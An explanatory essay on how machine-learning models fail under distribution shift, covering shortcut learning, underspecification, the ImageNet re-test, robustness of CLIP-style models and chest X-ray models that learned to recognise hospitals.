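# How machine-learning systems fail in use, and how that shapes practitioners' views of the technology

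## How models are trained, tested and put to use

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a spam filter, a programmer could write the rules by hand. With machine learning, she instead collects thousands of messages that people have labelled as spam or ordinary mail, and an algorithm searches for a rule, called a model, that reproduces the labels. Much the same method, with more data and larger models, produces software that reads medical scans, steers cars and writes code.

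Models often do worse in use than they did in testing. Dealing with that shortfall is part of the job for practitioners, the people who build, deploy or maintain machine-learning systems or rely on them daily in technical work. Their experience bears on wider disagreements about how far to trust today's AI systems, how fast they will improve, and how soon they can run without anyone checking them.

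### Training, testing and deployment

Developers usually split a collection of labelled examples at random into two parts. An algorithm builds the model from one part, the training data. The developers hold back the rest as test data, because a model can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that the whole field depends on. After testing, developers deploy the model on real inputs, and its outputs then have consequences.

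Using a test score to predict performance in deployment assumes that the training, test and deployment data all come from the same distribution. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs and with what right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that splitting the data at random satisfies this assumption for the training and test sets. No comparable step ensures that deployment data come from the same distribution.

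In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery said that equality between the training and deployment distributions "is never true in the real world", partly because the world keeps changing after data collection stops. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), more mildly called the assumption "often violated". Beery is surely right if the assumption means exact equality. But Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton point out in *Failing Loudly* (2019) that distributions shift constantly and that many of the changes are harmless, so in practice a difference matters only if it affects something the model depends on.

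### Error in testing and error in use

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write f for the model, x for an input and y for the right answer. The loss L is 1 when the model's answer f(x) is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting the pair (x, y) in the training and test data, and Q(x, y) the probability of meeting it in deployment. The expected error is the average loss, weighted by how common each case is:

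R(f; P) = Σ P(x, y) · L(y, f(x))

R(f; Q) = Σ Q(x, y) · L(y, f(x))

The model and the loss are the same in both lines and only the weights differ. A test score estimates R(f; P). Subtracting one line from the other gives the change in error on deployment:

R(f; Q) − R(f; P) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] · L(y, f(x))

The model's error therefore rises when the cases it gets wrong are, taken together, more common in deployment than in testing. A low test error, R(f; P), may only mean that those cases were rare in the test data.

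The rise in f's error rate from P to Q cannot exceed the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single set of cases, since "everything f gets wrong" is one such set. When P and Q barely overlap, this limit is close to 100% and guarantees nothing useful. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap places. Every right answer becomes wrong, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures. Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, no method can guarantee good performance under Q.

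Suppose a model that reads scans is right on 95% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones. Blurred scans make up 10% of the test data but 50% of the scans at the hospital that buys the model.

Accuracy in testing: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 91.5%

Accuracy in use: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 77.5%

Errors rise from 85 to 225 per thousand scans, although the model has not changed. Accuracy falls by 14 percentage points because the share of blurred scans grows by 40 points and the model is 35 points less accurate on blurred scans than on clear ones (0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14). The same increase in blurred scans would not reduce the accuracy of a model that read both kinds equally well.

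A bigger test set would not have helped. With 1,000 test scans, the 95% margin of error around 91.5% is about 1.7 points either way, and with 10,000 it is about half a point. The developers would only have become more certain of a number that does not apply to the hospital. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter in a textbook on measuring AI, explains more generally that more test items and tighter intervals improve the estimate of performance on the test's own distribution but do not show that the result carries over to other conditions.

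It would have helped to score the blurred scans separately and find out how many the hospital produces. If each blurred test scan is counted five times (0.50 / 0.10) and each clear one about 0.56 times (0.50 / 0.90), the test accuracy is 77.5%. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and Dive into Deep Learning shows how to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment inputs. The method fails if the original data contain no blurred scans, because calculating their weight would then mean dividing by zero.

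It also requires someone to anticipate blur. Beery recounts a social media exchange about robot vacuum cleaners. The makers had gathered a large set of images of dog mess so that the machines would stop driving through it. A customer replied that he wished they had done the same for rugs, because his machine mistook black stripes for cliffs.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen names for the same idea, and contradictory definitions of "covariate shift". They classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes, and Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, illustrates much the same scheme with a spam filter.

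Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), while P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. The customers' emails are much longer than the training emails and come from another time zone, but the same signs still indicate spam. The blurred scans are another example.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each class is. P(y) changes, while P(x | y), which describes what members of each class look like, stays the same. Raschka's filter is trained on data that are half spam and then used on mail that is one-tenth spam. Accuracy alone can hide the effect of this shift. Suppose the filter classifies 90% of each class correctly. Its accuracy is 90% in both settings, but the share of flagged messages that are spam falls from 90% in testing to 50% in the customer's mailbox. Out of 100 messages in that mailbox, the filter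 catches 9 of the 10 spam messages and also flags 9 of the 90 good ones.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, P(y | x). For example, when spammers adopt a new tactic, wording that used to mark a harmless message may now mark spam. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rate this the hardest of the three. It is hard because the old labels are now wrong and reweighting cannot correct them, so someone has to collect new ones.

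Inputs and their relation to the output can also change together, a case that the same 2012 paper considered impossible to solve. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) has since derived a single bound on error that covers both changes, with estimates of each from finite samples. The paper also fixes a gap in the older definitions, which gave P(y | x) no value for inputs that never occurred in training, so it made little sense to ask how much it had changed when such inputs appeared in deployment. These advances help measure a shift, but practitioners still have to repair the model afterwards.

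Some shifts are present from the start because of how people gathered the data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students as the healthy group. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease.

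Other shifts, which engineers call drift, build up while the model is in use. A shop's recommendation system that works well in winter may keep offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Sometimes the model itself causes the shift. If a lender favors applicants in Oxford shoes over those in sneakers because its model links Oxfords to repayment, applicants may start wearing Oxfords to get approved, and shoes will no longer predict repayment as well.

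### Brittleness, shortcuts and silent failure

Every model makes some mistakes on data just like its test data. The scan model misreads 5% of clear scans, which is ordinary error that its test score already includes. Brittleness, by contrast, is a large loss of performance after a change in conditions that a competent person would hardly notice or would easily handle. The model's fall to 60% on the blurred scans shows brittleness if radiologists still read 93% of them correctly, but if radiologists also fall to 60%, the scans are simply hard.

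In one of Beery's examples, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a pig with 91% confidence, but adding a faint pattern of noise, computed for the purpose, can make it label the picture "airliner". The two pictures look identical to a person. This is weak evidence about everyday use, because someone has to alter the image deliberately. In her other example, which involves no attacker, a model built on street images of Cambridge starts to fail once there is snow on the ground.

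One common source of brittleness is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been sorting the pictures by position.

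At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons have fewer because they are smaller). All three also work on test pictures from the same source, so developers cannot tell from the test score which one the network uses. A shortcut therefore differs from overfitting, which developers can detect by testing the network on held-out data. When many models do equally well on the test data but behave differently in deployment, this is called underspecification.

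Random mistakes are scattered across cases, so a second model or a second look has a fair chance of catching them, and they occur in use at roughly the rate measured in testing. Shortcut errors affect a whole class of cases at once, and a second model trained on the same data may well make the same errors. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that miss cows on a beach because the cows in the training pictures stand on grass. They think more data of the same sort would help little, because even very large datasets keep systematic biases of this kind.

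When conventional software has a fault, it often fails to compile or stops with an error message. A model given a snowy street or a cow on a beach still returns an answer in the usual format, often with the usual confidence. A wrong output that looks normal and raises no error message is called a silent failure. Rabanser and colleagues note in *Failing Loudly* that a team cannot directly compute its model's error in deployment without correct labels for the new data, which often arrive late or never. They propose comparing the incoming inputs statistically with the training inputs and raising an alarm when the two diverge. This can catch new kinds of input, but not a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same.

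### Language models and agents

A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People direct it with written instructions, and the same model can translate a letter, answer a medical question or write a program. This makes it harder to evaluate with the usual training and test data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay observes that these models learn from huge crawls of the web, so evaluators do not know what a model has already seen, and a good score may reflect practice on similar questions. There is also no single deployment distribution to compare with the test, since users may type anything. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Its inputs include the results of its own earlier steps, and its mistakes can be actions, such as deleting a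 file. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent brittle if it fails because a database returns its columns in another order, or because a customer writes "end my plan" where the test said "cancel my subscription". It also examines whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task.

### Three claims inside the humble view

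People who have watched models fail often call for humility about what machine learning can do. That view mixes three claims. The first, about present reliability, is that today's systems do not succeed consistently and predictably enough across repeated runs and changed conditions, whatever their average score. The second, about near-term capability, is that systems of the next few years will still be unable to do certain tasks even at their best. The third, about near-term autonomy, is that systems will rarely operate without a person checking each output before it takes effect, or will do so only in narrow uses.

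A person can hold any one of these views without the others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and that a weaker one can be very dependable within a narrow range of work. An engineer may distrust the current scan model and still expect next year's version to read blurred scans better than she does.

A system's autonomy is distinct from its capability because somebody has to grant it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision and grade it by the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The user then becomes a collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as autonomy increases. A very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy, while a spam filter has a lot because people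 let it move messages without checking each one first, even if they don't think it is very capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses the same distinction in a scheme for organisations, which decide how much an agent may do alone by considering its assessed capability along with the consequences of an error, the law and the expense of human checking. A doctor might therefore expect models to read scans better than she does within two years, but still expect to sign every report for the next ten.

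The claims also need different evidence. Anyone with labelled data from deployment can measure present reliability. The other two claims are forecasts, and the one about autonomy is partly a forecast about institutions. An engineer who complains that a model broke last night is reporting on present reliability, and inferring either forecast from that complaint requires a further argument.

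## Two experiments on what a test score predicts

Around 2020, two groups of researchers tested how well a test score predicts what a model will do on new data. One group collected new test images using an earlier collection procedure and scored existing models on them. The other trained the same model many times and compared the copies. The models in both experiments are now outdated, and developers have since moved to far larger and more varied training data, which removed part of the problem.

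### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Through most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on 50,000 of its pictures. CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of thumbnails, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck". Anyone building a model for either collection adjusted the model's settings, scored it on the same test pictures as everyone else, and adjusted again. After nearly ten years of this, people naturally worried that the best scores might partly reflect tuning to those particular pictures.

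Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in the same way the original teams had made the old ones. For ImageNet, they took candidate pictures from the image-hosting site Flickr, using only those uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to select every picture that showed, say, a goldfish. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers included original ImageNet pictures in the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then drew ten new pictures per category so that the new frequencies matched the old ones. After removing mislabelled pictures by hand, they had 10,000 pictures. For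 CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original, and the new set had 2,000 pictures.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Old pictures | New pictures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the old pictures) | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
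| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | ImageNet | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| PyramidNet (best on the old pictures) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| Random features (an older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. On a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%. The best entries in the annual ImageNet competition had scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues put the loss at about five years of progress.

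The ranking of the models barely changed. The top ImageNet model slipped to third and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet stayed 64th. A model's old score predicted its new one closely, along a straight line:

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes are above 1, so the gaps between models were wider on the new pictures than on the old ones. Two models 5 points apart on the old CIFAR-10 test would be about 8.5 points apart on the new one.

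### Over-tuned models or harder pictures

Chance cannot explain falls of this size. With 10,000 test pictures, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point either way.

The more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, tended to lose a little less accuracy on the new pictures than the others did. Over-tuning to the old test should have produced the opposite pattern, because the later models came after more rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concede that a milder form of over-tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

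They thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder, and they had direct evidence that small differences in difficulty matter. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, they drew two more test sets using pictures that the workers had selected more often. In the main new set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.73, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old level. In the two additional sets, it was 3.2 points below at a frequency of 0.85 and 2.1 points above at 0.93. All three sets held correctly labelled pictures from the same website, yet the choice among them moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best neural networks after AlexNet.

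Recht and colleagues also sketched a model of how harder pictures could lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each image classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1 as the number inside it rises. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

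accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Suppose the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied. The number inside Φ then falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.34 turns PNASNet's 82.9% into 72.9%, AlexNet's 56.5% into 43.0% and the Fisher vectors' 35.1% into 23.5%, all within about a point of the measured ImageNet values. The researchers offered the model only as an illustration, and a good fit does not prove it, but a single increase in difficulty is enough to produce the falls in three systems of very different quality.

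### How much of the fall was brittleness

If the new pictures were harder for people too, much of the fall in the models' accuracy does not count as brittleness. The new CIFAR-10 pictures do not seem to have been harder for people. Recht and colleagues tested volunteers on the old and new pictures that were hardest for the models, and average human accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets.

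For ImageNet, by contrast, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching of selection frequencies, which they describe in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The raw Flickr pool contains many doubtful pictures, and some of them score high by chance. ImageNet's own pictures had already survived one round of selection, so a high score for one of them was more likely to be correct. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, a few fair ones will land heads each time and seem to match the rigged coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

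In their simplified version of the problem, n workers judge each picture, and the resulting test set is a mixture. A share n/(n + α + β) has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, where α and β describe how those frequencies vary within the Flickr pool. The rest is effectively a random draw from that pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 4 pictures in every 14 are effectively random draws. With fewer workers, the random share grows. Consistent with this, when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on real data with only five workers' votes, the fall in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

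They then had 40 workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the 2019 measurements had put the new pictures slightly ahead. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the average 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Recht and colleagues were therefore right that the new pictures were harder, but had missed the reason. Because people also hesitated more over the new pictures, most of the ImageNet fall is weak evidence of brittleness.

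Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, raised another objection. ImageNet's usual scoring accepts only one answer, even for a photograph of a desk that shows a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp. They tested 315 models, including recent ones, and under the usual rule all of them still scored roughly 6 to 14 points lower on the new pictures than on the old ones. When any valid label counted as correct, 78 of the models lost less than one point, though others lost as much as 11. By their count, about 48% of the new pictures have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones.

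That last comparison needs care because different teams labelled the two sets of pictures. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, based on 1,000 hand-checked pictures from each set, in which the difference was much smaller (34.4% against 30.0%). If the new pictures were simply labelled more generously, the rescoring overstates how well the models do on them. A good model's true score probably fell by a few points, but nobody has established the exact figure.

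None of these corrections changes the ranking, so a team could still use the old test to pick the better of two image classifiers. It could not use that test to promise a customer 83% accuracy, because a small change in how the photographs were selected shifted every score.

### Underspecification in an epidemic forecast

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares models that ought to have been interchangeable, whereas the re-test compared different ones. The authors, most of them at Google, start with an epidemic forecast simple enough to work out by hand.

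Let s be the share of the population that can still catch the disease and i the share currently infected. Infected people pass the disease on at a rate β per day and recover at a rate γ per day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

ds/dt = −β · s · i

di/dt = β · s · i − γ · i

At the start, almost everyone can catch the disease, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt = (β − γ) · i. Cases therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β or γ individually.

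Suppose one forecaster's software estimates β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and another's estimates β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5. In both cases β − γ is 0.1, so infections double about every seven days, and ten cases in a city of a million people become roughly 200 after a month. Holding back some of the early counts as test data would not distinguish the two pairs, since both fit those counts equally well.

To find the peak, write R for β/γ and divide the second equation by the first, which gives di/ds = −1 + 1/(R · s). Starting from s = 1 and i = 0, this integrates to i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R. Infections stop rising when s has fallen to 1/R, and putting that value in gives

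peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

For the first pair, R is 2 and the peak is 1 − 1.693/2, or about 15% of the population. For the second, R is 1.2 and the peak is 1 − 1.182/1.2, or about 1.5%. The first forecast has about 153,000 people infected at once, and the second about 15,000.

In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the arbitrary value from which the software began its search. Doctors could tell which pair of rates was closer to the true rates by following a few dozen patients, because people stay infectious for ten days under the first pair and two days under the second.

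### Fifty copies of one network

Neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them can fit the same data. To see whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks repeatedly with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a network's starting values. After confirming that the resulting networks had nearly equal test scores, they ran stress tests, which use altered or specially chosen inputs to check for a particular weakness. If the training data had pushed every network towards the same flaw, they should all have failed alike. A wide spread in the stress-test results would mean that the training and the ordinary test had not determined how a network would behave on those inputs.

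In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a normal curve, about one copy in six would score above 22% and one in six below 17.5%. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated pictures.

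The average copy also lost 56 points to pixelation, and choosing the best seed would have recovered at most a small part of that. The researchers then tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The copies averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. So underspecification explains why equally good copies differ, but it explains very little of why they all did badly on these photographs.

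The differences between copies mattered more in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to the task of deciding whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences about people in various jobs, each worded so that the answer was clear without regard to gender. The researchers measured how closely each model's leaning towards "he" or "she" followed the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models and had almost no relation to accuracy. The models could do the task without relying heavily on stereotypes, but nothing in the training required them to.

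The researchers also trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used five seeds for each of three network designs. On the ordinary test, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The researchers then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Those details mostly reflect how a ward runs, although kidney function varies somewhat over the day. The versions performed worse, and their scores varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records.

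In a preliminary check, a version trained without time stamps did as well on the ordinary test. The hospital could therefore have removed the model's dependence on them without lowering test accuracy, had someone checked for it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for each application. They also warn that a stress-test result describes one trained copy and may not hold for the next. Retraining a model on the same data can change how it behaves in use while its test score stays the same, which is one reason engineers often release a new version to a few users first.

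Comparing copies of a model trained with different random seeds can miss a shortcut that raises the test score, as in some X-ray models. Every copy is likely to learn the shortcut, and they will then all make the same errors.

### What larger and more varied training data changed

D'Amour and colleagues ran the same image tests on a larger network called BiT, which its developers had first trained on about 300 million images and then adapted to ImageNet. BiT scored 86.2% on the ordinary test, 55.5% on pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, and 52.0% on ObjectNet, twice ResNet-50's score. Some of the improvement came from the network's larger size. Scores still varied among the 30 copies of BiT, even though the copies shared the first stage of training and differed only in the second. The standard deviation of their scores was 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with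 0.1 on the ordinary test.

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learns from a very large number of pictures and their accompanying text. It classifies a photograph by picking the best fit from a list of category names the user supplies, so it needs no ImageNet training examples. Older classifiers all lay near lines like the ones Recht and colleagues had drawn, so a given ImageNet score came with a predictable loss on shifted pictures. CLIP lay well above the line, meaning it did much better on shifted pictures than its ImageNet score predicted. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), it shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%, which would reduce a loss of 40 points to 10. The figure is an average over seven sets of pictures, so it can't be used to work out how much of the fall in the 2019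 re-test CLIP would have avoided.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also places CLIP far above the old line, on an average of five test sets including the rebuilt ImageNet test. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) calls the largest CLIP model the first of its kind with robustness comparable to people's across a wide range of ImageNet shifts, though with some loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself.

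CLIP differed from earlier models in both its training pictures and its use of captions, and researchers wanted to know which had made it more robust. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes training some models on ImageNet pictures with their captions and others on the same pictures with the usual category labels. On most of the shifts, both groups lay near the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Captions on a narrow set of pictures were evidently not enough, so the breadth of CLIP's training data is the most likely cause. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* argues that captions also contribute.

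More recent results are consistent with the idea that varied data matters, but they do not isolate its effect. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), a later model called SigLIP2 was the most robust in nearly every test, and the researchers tentatively credit a more diverse mix of training data. A version of CLIP deliberately designed for robustness did less well, scoring only 34% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ordinary ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. The models also did much worse at marking out objects in a picture when the researchers added misleading text to the image or worded the request adversarially.

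### Natural shifts in WILDS

The ImageNet re-test tried to keep everything the same, and pixelation is a change that researchers make on purpose. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, including Sara Beery, instead assembled a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real work. The test data keep the same labels as the training data but come from different settings, according to *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025).

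*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes three of the datasets. In iWildCam, a model identifies which of 182 animal species appear in pictures from automatic cameras, and the test cameras are in new places with different backgrounds, light and vegetation. In FMoW, it sorts satellite images from different years and regions into 62 kinds of land use. In Camelyon17, it looks for tumours in images of tissue. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) lists other datasets, which cover subjects such as wheat, molecules and online comments.

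WILDS also let researchers check how widely the most reassuring result of the re-test, the stable ranking, holds. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data for the wildlife and satellite images, across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relationship was weaker for the tissue images, so a hospital choosing between two tumour detectors has less reason to trust their test ranking than someone choosing between two wildlife classifiers.

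CLIP's broad training helps less with these specialised pictures. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), an older OpenAI CLIP model did poorly on both iWildCam and FMoW, but improved substantially after the researchers trained it further on examples from each task. That makes sense if CLIP's robustness comes from similar pictures in its training data, since the web has far more photographs of dogs and sofas than night-time shots from a camera strapped to a tree. Because the model is older, the result is weak evidence of how the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

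### Where the gap is now

On everyday photographs, the gap between test accuracy and accuracy under a natural shift has narrowed greatly but not closed. Researchers still test on the rebuilt ImageNet pictures, for example in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026). The larger losses now seem to come from inputs less like ordinary web photographs. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle both images and text, warns that models that score well on familiar data may do much worse on medical images, charts, documents and screenshots. It also describes tests in which someone edits a number in a chart, which changes the right answer, but the model often still gives the old one.

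The wording of a request is another source of shift. Older image classifiers did not face it because they took no instructions. *From Pixels to Prompts* notes that current benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically, so a high score does not show whether a model can handle an ordinary paraphrase.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes a way to study this in language models using real conversations. The researchers train a model on prompts from one group of users, such as people in one city, and test it on prompts from another group. They also train a second copy on the other group's prompts and test both copies on the same questions. Because the questions are equally hard for both, a difference between the copies' answers reflects the shift in training data. Recht and colleagues had no such comparison, so later researchers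 had to work out how much of the fall in ImageNet scores came from harder pictures.

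## Medical models in new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the way their staff record diagnoses, so a medical model almost always meets some distribution shift when it moves to a new one. The problems that follow vary widely. An X-ray model learned to recognise hospitals, a sepsis model relied on cues from the doctors it was supposed to warn, and an eye-screening model rejected many of the photographs taken in busy clinics. In this section, "practitioners" means the doctors and nurses who work with such models and the hospital staff who install and check them.

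### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, a second on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

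They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on the two mixed | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
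| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two networks each did clearly worse at the other's hospital. They also did worse in Indiana, but that could be due to chance, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The network trained on images from both hospitals did about as well on each hospital's images as the network trained on that hospital alone. It did far better on the mixed images, with an AUC of 0.931, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Anyone who knows which hospital an X-ray came from can therefore make a good guess at the diagnosis without looking at the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked the mixed images by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861.

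That number follows from the definition of the AUC, which is how often a patient with pneumonia is ranked above a patient without it, across all possible pairs. The mixed test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the pneumonia rates above, about 73% of pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and ranking by hospital alone gets all of these right. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so ranking by hospital is no better than chance. In the last 2%, the patient with pneumonia is from NIH and the other is from Mount Sinai, so ranking by hospital gives the wrong answer.

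Hospital only: 0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.86

Suppose the third network also gets the 73% right by recognising the hospital, and does only as well on same-hospital pairs as it did within each hospital. Mount Sinai pairs make up 18.5% of all pairs, and NIH pairs make up 6.8%.

Hospital plus lungs: 0.73 × 1 + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.93

That is the measured score. The network's apparent gain from seeing more data needs no better reading of lungs to explain it.

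Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average nearly 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images were responsible, but could not say exactly which ones.

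Their most convincing evidence is an experiment in which they changed only how common pneumonia was at the two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. Every training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Swapping the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. A developer who tested only on images from the training hospitals would have picked one of the unbalanced training sets, although both led to worse results in Indiana.

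Keeping a model in the hospital where it was trained only partly protects against failure. At Mount Sinai, a network identified without error whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had black and white reversed, which the researchers discovered only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the type of machine to help predict pneumonia even within one hospital.

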